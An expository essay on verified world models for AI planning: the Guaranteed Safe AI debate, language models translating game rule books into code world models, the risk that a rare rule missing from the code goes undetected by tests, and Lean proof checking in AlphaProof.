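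Defenders reply that an incomplete model can still be safe to rely on if it is conservative. A *sound overapproximation* allows everything the real system could do, and possibly more. The tank's abstraction is one because it covers every inflow from 1 to 2 litres a second without predicting the actual inflow.

This works for the tank because the range is narrow. Suppose the engineers widen it to between 0 and 2 litres to also allow for a valve that jams shut. The level could then fall by a litre every second whatever the controller did. No strategy could guarantee that the tank never ran dry, so there would be no shield. One reader of the same defence asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model in which any message might cause any reaction would be sound, but a verifier using it would have to reject every message.

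Another reply is that the guarantee can be probabilistic. Dickson describes advocates as believing that proofs can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%". Agustin Martinez Suñe objects that the 2024 paper allows a specification to limit the probability of harm. The engineers could then accept a small risk of a jammed valve instead of preparing for one at every moment. This makes the requirement achievable, but the probability of a jam becomes part of the model and can be wrong too. Goodall and Belardinelli's bound has the same weakness because it holds only if the learned probabilities are already very accurate.

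Ammann's plan also includes monitoring a system in use to check whether observations still fit the model. The guarantee depends on the model, so monitoring is useful even when there is a guarantee. A critic commenting on the defence calls monitoring an excellent idea but goes too far in saying that a real guarantee would make it pointless. With the stronger pump, the level could rise from 93 to 96 litres in the first second, although the abstraction allows 95 at most. A monitor that could override the three-second requirement would still have time to close the valve. It might not be able to prevent a harm that is immediate or that nobody measures.

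The most convincing reply is to limit the proposal to narrow domains, where an AI system solves a defined problem and people use the checked result without freely interacting with the system. Ammann's examples include balancing a power grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials, and she aims for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Even models for narrow domains take a lot of human work. One ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry while building models of the industry's supply chains.

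Narrowing the domain gives up some of the original ambition, because it would exclude an open-ended assistant that talks to people. The critic who asked about psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain, and there is no good estimate. Software is best suited to verification because the program is already written in a formal language. Proofs about software still depend on assumptions about the hardware and on people writing the specification correctly.

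## Rules written as code by a language model

Few domains have a rules engine like AlphaZero's, but many more have rules written in ordinary language, such as the rule book of a board game. A language model can translate a rule book into a *code world model*, a program that a planner can use for search as AlphaZero used its hand-written rules. Engineers can read such a program, so if the translation is correct, it could also serve as the auditable world model that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal requires.

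A language model could also play a game without any program, by choosing moves directly or by predicting the next state whenever the planner needs one. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested the second option on a 12-step planning task. Planning with states predicted by a language model scored 0, while random actions scored 3.8 and planning with generated code scored 7.5, the same as planning with the true rules. The predictions were also slow, taking 86 seconds per episode compared with 0.03 for the code, so the search looked only two steps ahead instead of three. Formatting may explain part of the failure, because the test treated any unreadable reply as "nothing changes".

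### From a rule book to a program

The main study of code world models in games comes from Google DeepMind. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, begin with five recorded games in which every player moved at random. For each step, the recording contains the state, the legal moves, the rewards and what each player could see. The researchers give these recordings to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, together with the rules in plain English and a list of functions to write in Python:

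| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| get_legal_actions | The moves available in a state |
| apply_action | The state that follows a move |
| get_current_player | Whose turn it is, or a code for the end of the game |
| get_rewards | Each player's reward |
| get_observations | What each player can see |

These functions supply all three things AlphaZero gets from its engine: the legal moves, the state after each move and whether the game has ended. Dice rolls and card deals count as moves by an extra player called "chance", so every function always returns the same output for the same input.

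The first draft often contains mistakes, so the system turns every recorded step into a test. It runs the draft on the recorded state and move, then compares the result with what happened. Suppose a draft of tic-tac-toe places the mark correctly but doesn't pass the turn to the other player. The test fails, and the system sends the code back to the language model with the error message and a request to fix it. The share of tests that a draft passes is its *transition accuracy*. Repairs continue until transition accuracy reaches 100% or the system has called the language model 500 times.

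Lehrach and colleagues tried two methods, one that made all the repairs in a single long conversation and one that kept a tree of drafts. With the tree, the system usually picks a draft that passes many tests or has had few repairs, so it can abandon a draft that repairs aren't improving. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four needed two calls to the language model on average, a new chess variant about five and backgammon about 17.

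The system then plays by Monte Carlo tree search over the finished program, with 1,000 simulations per move. It has no neural network to evaluate positions. It usually values a new node by playing random moves from there to the end of the game ten times and averaging the results. For two of the games, it instead uses an evaluation function written by the language model. The recordings don't contain correct position values to test such a function against, so the system generates several functions and chooses between them by tournament.

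Games with hidden information need one more function. Suppose a deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, and the program holds the king. Its opponent could have either of the other two cards, so before each simulation the function picks one that is consistent with all the program's observations. It does this by proposing a complete history of the game. A test replays this history in the generated code and checks that it reproduces the program's observations.

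The recordings revealed the hidden cards in the "open deck" experiments, but in the "closed deck" experiments they contained only one player's observations and moves. The closed deck tests therefore had to rely on replayed histories and a check that random games ran to the end without errors.

### Results on ten games

Lehrach and colleagues tested the system on ten games, half of them with hidden information. They invented four of the games themselves so that these could not have been in Gemini's training data. The system's opponents included Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, given the same rules and recordings, and the same tree search running on the game's true code.

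The system matched or beat Gemini in nine games. The exception was Hand of War, one of the new games, in which it won about a third of its matches and lost more than half. These are the results for the games without hidden information, with 100 matches from each side of the board:

| Game | Against Gemini (win–draw–loss) | Wins by forfeit | Against search with the true code (win–draw–loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
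| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–0–185 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–0–103 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–195–0 | 0 | 0–200–0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 182–1–17 | 0 | 125–0–75 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–73–60 |

A player that fails to give a legal move in time forfeits the game. Gemini forfeited every game of backgammon and nearly every game of the chess variant, so the generated code's wins there show that it followed the rules better, but are weak evidence of better strategy. The results in Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence of stronger play, because Gemini almost always moved legally in those games and still lost.

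The system played about as well as search with the true code in four of the five games. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither side clearly wins in any of the five, but their detailed results show that the system lost 185 of 200 backgammon games. The backgammon programs had passed every test and predicted 99.93% of new transitions correctly. The researchers do not explain the losses. A few wrong transitions might have been enough to cause them, or the programs might have had a fault that transition accuracy does not measure.

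The method failed on gin rummy, a card game in which a round ends with several stages of scoring. The language model used all 500 calls without producing a correct program. Its accuracy was about 78% on the recorded games and 75% on new ones according to the paper's table for open-deck games, but 84% and 79% according to the text. The system still beat Gemini, which forfeited 99% of its games when playing one side and all of them when playing the other. Against search with the true code, the system forfeited 94% of its games, and it lost slightly on average to a player that picked legal moves at random. In the closed-deck version, its function for guessing hidden cards passed only about 6% of its tests.

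A generated program can also serve as a training simulator. Lehrach and colleagues trained networks for 10 million steps inside the programs for every game except gin rummy, and the networks then beat random players in the real versions of those games. In games without hidden information, tree search over the same programs usually beat the networks.

### Compared with MuZero

Lehrach and colleagues gave their system much more information about the rules than MuZero had, including a written description and the legal moves at every recorded step. Their system therefore needs only five games, while MuZero stored up to a million.

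The generated code lists the legal moves at every node, computes each new position and checks whether the game is over. A state is an ordinary Python data structure, such as a list of the marks on a board, so a person can read any node in the tree. In generalised tic-tac-toe, for example, a player needs four marks in a row on a 6 by 6 board to win. A programmer could change the four to five in the code, and the next search would follow the new rule.

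MuZero has an advantage at the root of the search tree because it gets the legal moves there from the real game. In Lehrach and colleagues' matches, the system had only the list of legal moves from its own program, and an error in that list could make it forfeit. A mask taken from the real game would have prevented illegal moves, but the search would still have planned with the wrong rules.

MuZero's learned model and a model written as code also tend to fail in different places. MuZero's is less reliable on unusual moves. Code that implements a rule correctly applies it in every position, but if the code omits a rule, the model is wrong wherever that rule matters, including in positions that decide games between strong players.

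### A rare rule that the tests miss

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows that a program can pass every test on random games and still lose because of one missing rule. Random games may never reach the positions where that rule matters.

Aguilar Martín altered a game to produce this effect. The original, a chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues, has a 5 by 5 board and is won by capturing the enemy general. It ends in a draw if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. Under the new rule, the player with more pieces at that point wins. Random players usually lose a general long before then, so the rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. Skilled players protect their generals, so their games last longer. Aguilar Martín estimates that the rule decides about half of skilled games, but this looks too high, since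 only 43% or 28% of such games reached the move limit in the preprint's own measurements.

Aguilar Martín then gave GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, a description of the game that left out the new rule, and about 40 random games as tests. In ten of 20 runs, the rule decided at least one of those games, and no program passed all the tests. In the other ten, the rule did not show up in the tests, and nine programs passed them all.

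To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín wrote a program by hand that was otherwise correct. Tree search using this program scored 0.404 per game against tree search with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. Tree search with the true rules scored 0.495 against itself, close to the expected half. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, and the difference of 0.091 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.117. If a planner's rules treat reaching the move limit as a draw, its search finds no benefit in protecting a lead in pieces as the limit approaches.

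The programs the language model wrote did worse, scoring 0.345, probably because they also contained other mistakes. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed the tests and scored 0.471.

The program without the rule was still correct in at least 98% of the states its search visited. Averaging over all states hides an error that affects very few of them, even if those few decide the game.

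The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. Aguilar Martín tried six other special rules in Connect Four and the chess variant, and every one that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games. In unaltered games, programs that passed the tests were almost always correct in the positions the search visited. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked a program on all 5,478 possible positions and found no error that could affect the search.

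### The danger formula

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from a missing rule:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

Score loss is the drop in score when the rule is missing, rarity is the share of random games in which the rule has a visible effect, and N is the number of random games used as tests. The rule has no visible effect in a single game with probability 1 − rarity, so the probability that it has no visible effect in any of N independent games is (1 − rarity)^N.

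For the altered chess game, the play cost is 0.091 and the rarity is 2.5%. With 20 test games, the chance of missing the rule is 0.975²⁰, or about 0.60, and the danger is about 0.055. With 100 games, the chance falls to about 0.08 and the danger to 0.007. The table compares this rule with a more common one and a much rarer one, assuming the same play cost.

| Rarity | 5 test games | 20 test games | 40 test games | 100 test games |
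|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 2.5% | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| 0.1% | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.082 |

A hundred random games are enough for the first rule but nearly useless for the third. Lehrach and colleagues used only five recordings, and a rule that comes up in 2.5% of games would be missing from all five 88% of the time. But they also gave the language model a full description of the rules, so it could write code for a rule that never came up in the recordings. They then measured accuracy on another 100 games, some with skilled players, but did not use these games to repair the programs.

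The probability of missing the rule is exact if the games are independent. The resulting loss in performance has to be measured for each game and planner, but it has an upper limit. If two copies of a planner use the same random numbers, one with the correct program and one with the faulty program, they make identical choices until the search first uses a faulty part of the program. The loss therefore cannot exceed the probability that this happens during a game. The search can use the faulty part in positions that never arise on the board, so a record of the moves played is not enough to calculate the limit.

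The formula covers only missing rules that the tests fail to reveal. It assumes that the language model will add any missing rule a test reveals.

### Examples did not teach the rule

In Aguilar Martín's experiments, that assumption failed. The language model received examples in which the rule decided the game, but none of its programs contained the rule. With 54 examples from real games, accuracy stalled at about 96%. With 120 examples built from artificial positions, a larger version of GPT-5.4 damaged the rest of its program so badly that accuracy fell to 0.4%. These comparisons used one program per condition, so the scores are imprecise.

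A larger test drew at least 200 random games for each program and added new ones in every round of repair. All 40 programs, half from each model size, still lacked the rule. Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages had been cut short and did not show the correct results. After the fix, 12 more programs also lacked the rule, although repair had fixed almost everything else in nine of them.

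Aguilar Martín concludes that the language models translated the rules they were given and did not infer new ones. The evidence is strong for the two sizes of GPT-5.4 in this setting. A few trials with Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet gave the same result, but they are too few to show that all language models have this weakness. Aguilar Martín acknowledges that stronger models, or ones that can experiment with the code, might succeed.

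MuZero would probably handle this rule better. It trains on its own games, which reach the move limit more often as it improves, and its value network would learn that extra pieces matter at the limit. MuZero doesn't need a description of the rule, but it also doesn't produce code that a person could read to check whether it has learned the rule.

### The proposed remedies

Aguilar Martín's first recommendation is to complete the description of the rules before asking for code. When the description included the tiebreak, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt. This approach depends on people knowing all the rules, and checking the finished code against an incomplete rule book would not reveal a rule missing from both.

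The second recommendation is to test programs on the positions a planner visits, or to measure how well they play. Aguilar Martín demonstrates this with Beacon, a game invented for the purpose. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, that determines which moves are safe, and must make eight safe moves to survive. The players then guess each other's type, which they can work out from the moves they have seen. Skilled players always reach this final round, while two random players reach it about once in 65,536 games.

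One hand-built program worked out the opponent's type correctly until the final round and then reversed it. It passed 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 of its matches. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the random games with a skilled one, the program failed the tests with four errors. A systematic search that tried the deepest positions first also found the error, after examining 17 positions. Beacon suits this kind of search unusually well because every unsafe move ends the game at once. In most games the number of positions grows too fast for it to work.

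Both checks relied on a correct version of the game. If people already had the game's code, they could give it to the planner and would not need a language model to write another version. Without the code, they would have to record skilled play in the real environment and compare the program with the recordings. This is practical for an online game but harder for a machine that an incorrect plan could damage. Lehrach and colleagues hope to let their system update its program as it plays. Playing would provide such recordings, but the system would still have to infer missing rules from them.

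### Smaller models and uses beyond games

Lehrach and colleagues relied on a large language model and, for some games, many rounds of repair. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (May 2026), Serapio, Prakash and colleagues at Brown University tried to train a much smaller model to write the code in a single attempt. They started with Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it first on correct programs for 23 games, then by reinforcement learning with test results as the reward. They evaluated it on seven other games and compared it with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024.

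| Tests passed | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code has the required structure | 77.5% | 86.3% | 98.4% |
| Random games run consistently | 70.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% |
| Results follow the game's rules | 8.5% | 14.4% | 33.8% |
| Guessed histories fit the observations | 3.3% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| Overall | 47.3% | 53.2% | 66.7% |

The overall scores make the programs look better than they are, because a program can have the right structure and run without errors while implementing the wrong game. Even after training, the small model passed only about one in seven of the tests that compared results with the rules. Another language model wrote the examples for those tests, so some of the expected results may be wrong. Serapio and colleagues did not use the programs to play against anyone, so the effect on play is unknown. Comments in some of the generated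 code described guessing a hidden history as too difficult and noted that the code used a simplified version instead. A person reading the code could find these gaps, but MuZero's hidden state has no marker for parts of the game that the network has failed to learn.

Bai (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, applies code world models outside board and card games, generating code for navigation, grasping and pushing tasks. Plans made with this code succeeded 69% of the time on average, 23.5 percentage points more than with the best earlier code-based method. Planning with the true physics engine still worked better for pushing, where the result depends on exactly how objects touch. Checking a shortlist of promising plans in that engine closed most of the gap, but this still requires an accurate simulator.

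The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes Code2World, a system that predicts the next screen of a computer interface by writing it as a web page. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent writes and updates the program that decides what happens in a simulated world, and a video model draws the result. The program can keep an exact record of objects and quantities, which simulators learned from video tend not to track reliably.

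A chiller plant has no written rules for a language model to translate into code. Engineers can describe its pumps and valves, but the model would still have to infer from measurements how deposits and sensor drift affect them. Aguilar Martín's results give reason to doubt that the model would discover an effect nobody had described.

### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

DeepMind kept hand-written rules for mathematics, where exact ones already existed. AlphaProof, which the company announced in 2024, searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Its method builds on AlphaZero, with Lean as the rules engine. A state consists of the available facts and the goals still to prove. An action is a proof step written in Lean. Lean either rejects the step or returns the remaining goals.

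Suppose the goal is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, so the program has to find a whole number whose double is 2m + 2n. If it proposes m + n, Lean checks that 2(m + n) equals 2m + 2n and closes the goal. If it proposes m + n + 1, the check fails and that line of the search ends.

When no goals remain, a small core program called the kernel checks the complete proof. If the kernel accepts it, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the assumptions in the statement, provided that the kernel is correct and the proof adds no axioms of its own. Like AlphaZero's legal-move mask, this guarantee does not depend on the neural network that guides the search. Unlike a code world model, Lean was not written by the system that searches over it, and mathematicians use the same kernel to check their other Lean proofs.

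Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. With ordinary numbers, subtracting b from a and then adding b gives a. But Lean's natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and adding 5 gives 5 instead of 3. Choosing the wrong type of number could turn a true statement into a false one, or a hard problem into an easy one. Contradictory assumptions are worse. If a statement begins "suppose n is greater than 5 and less than 3", Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such n exists.

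For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the six. Lean checked the proofs, but people had to check that the translations matched the original problems.
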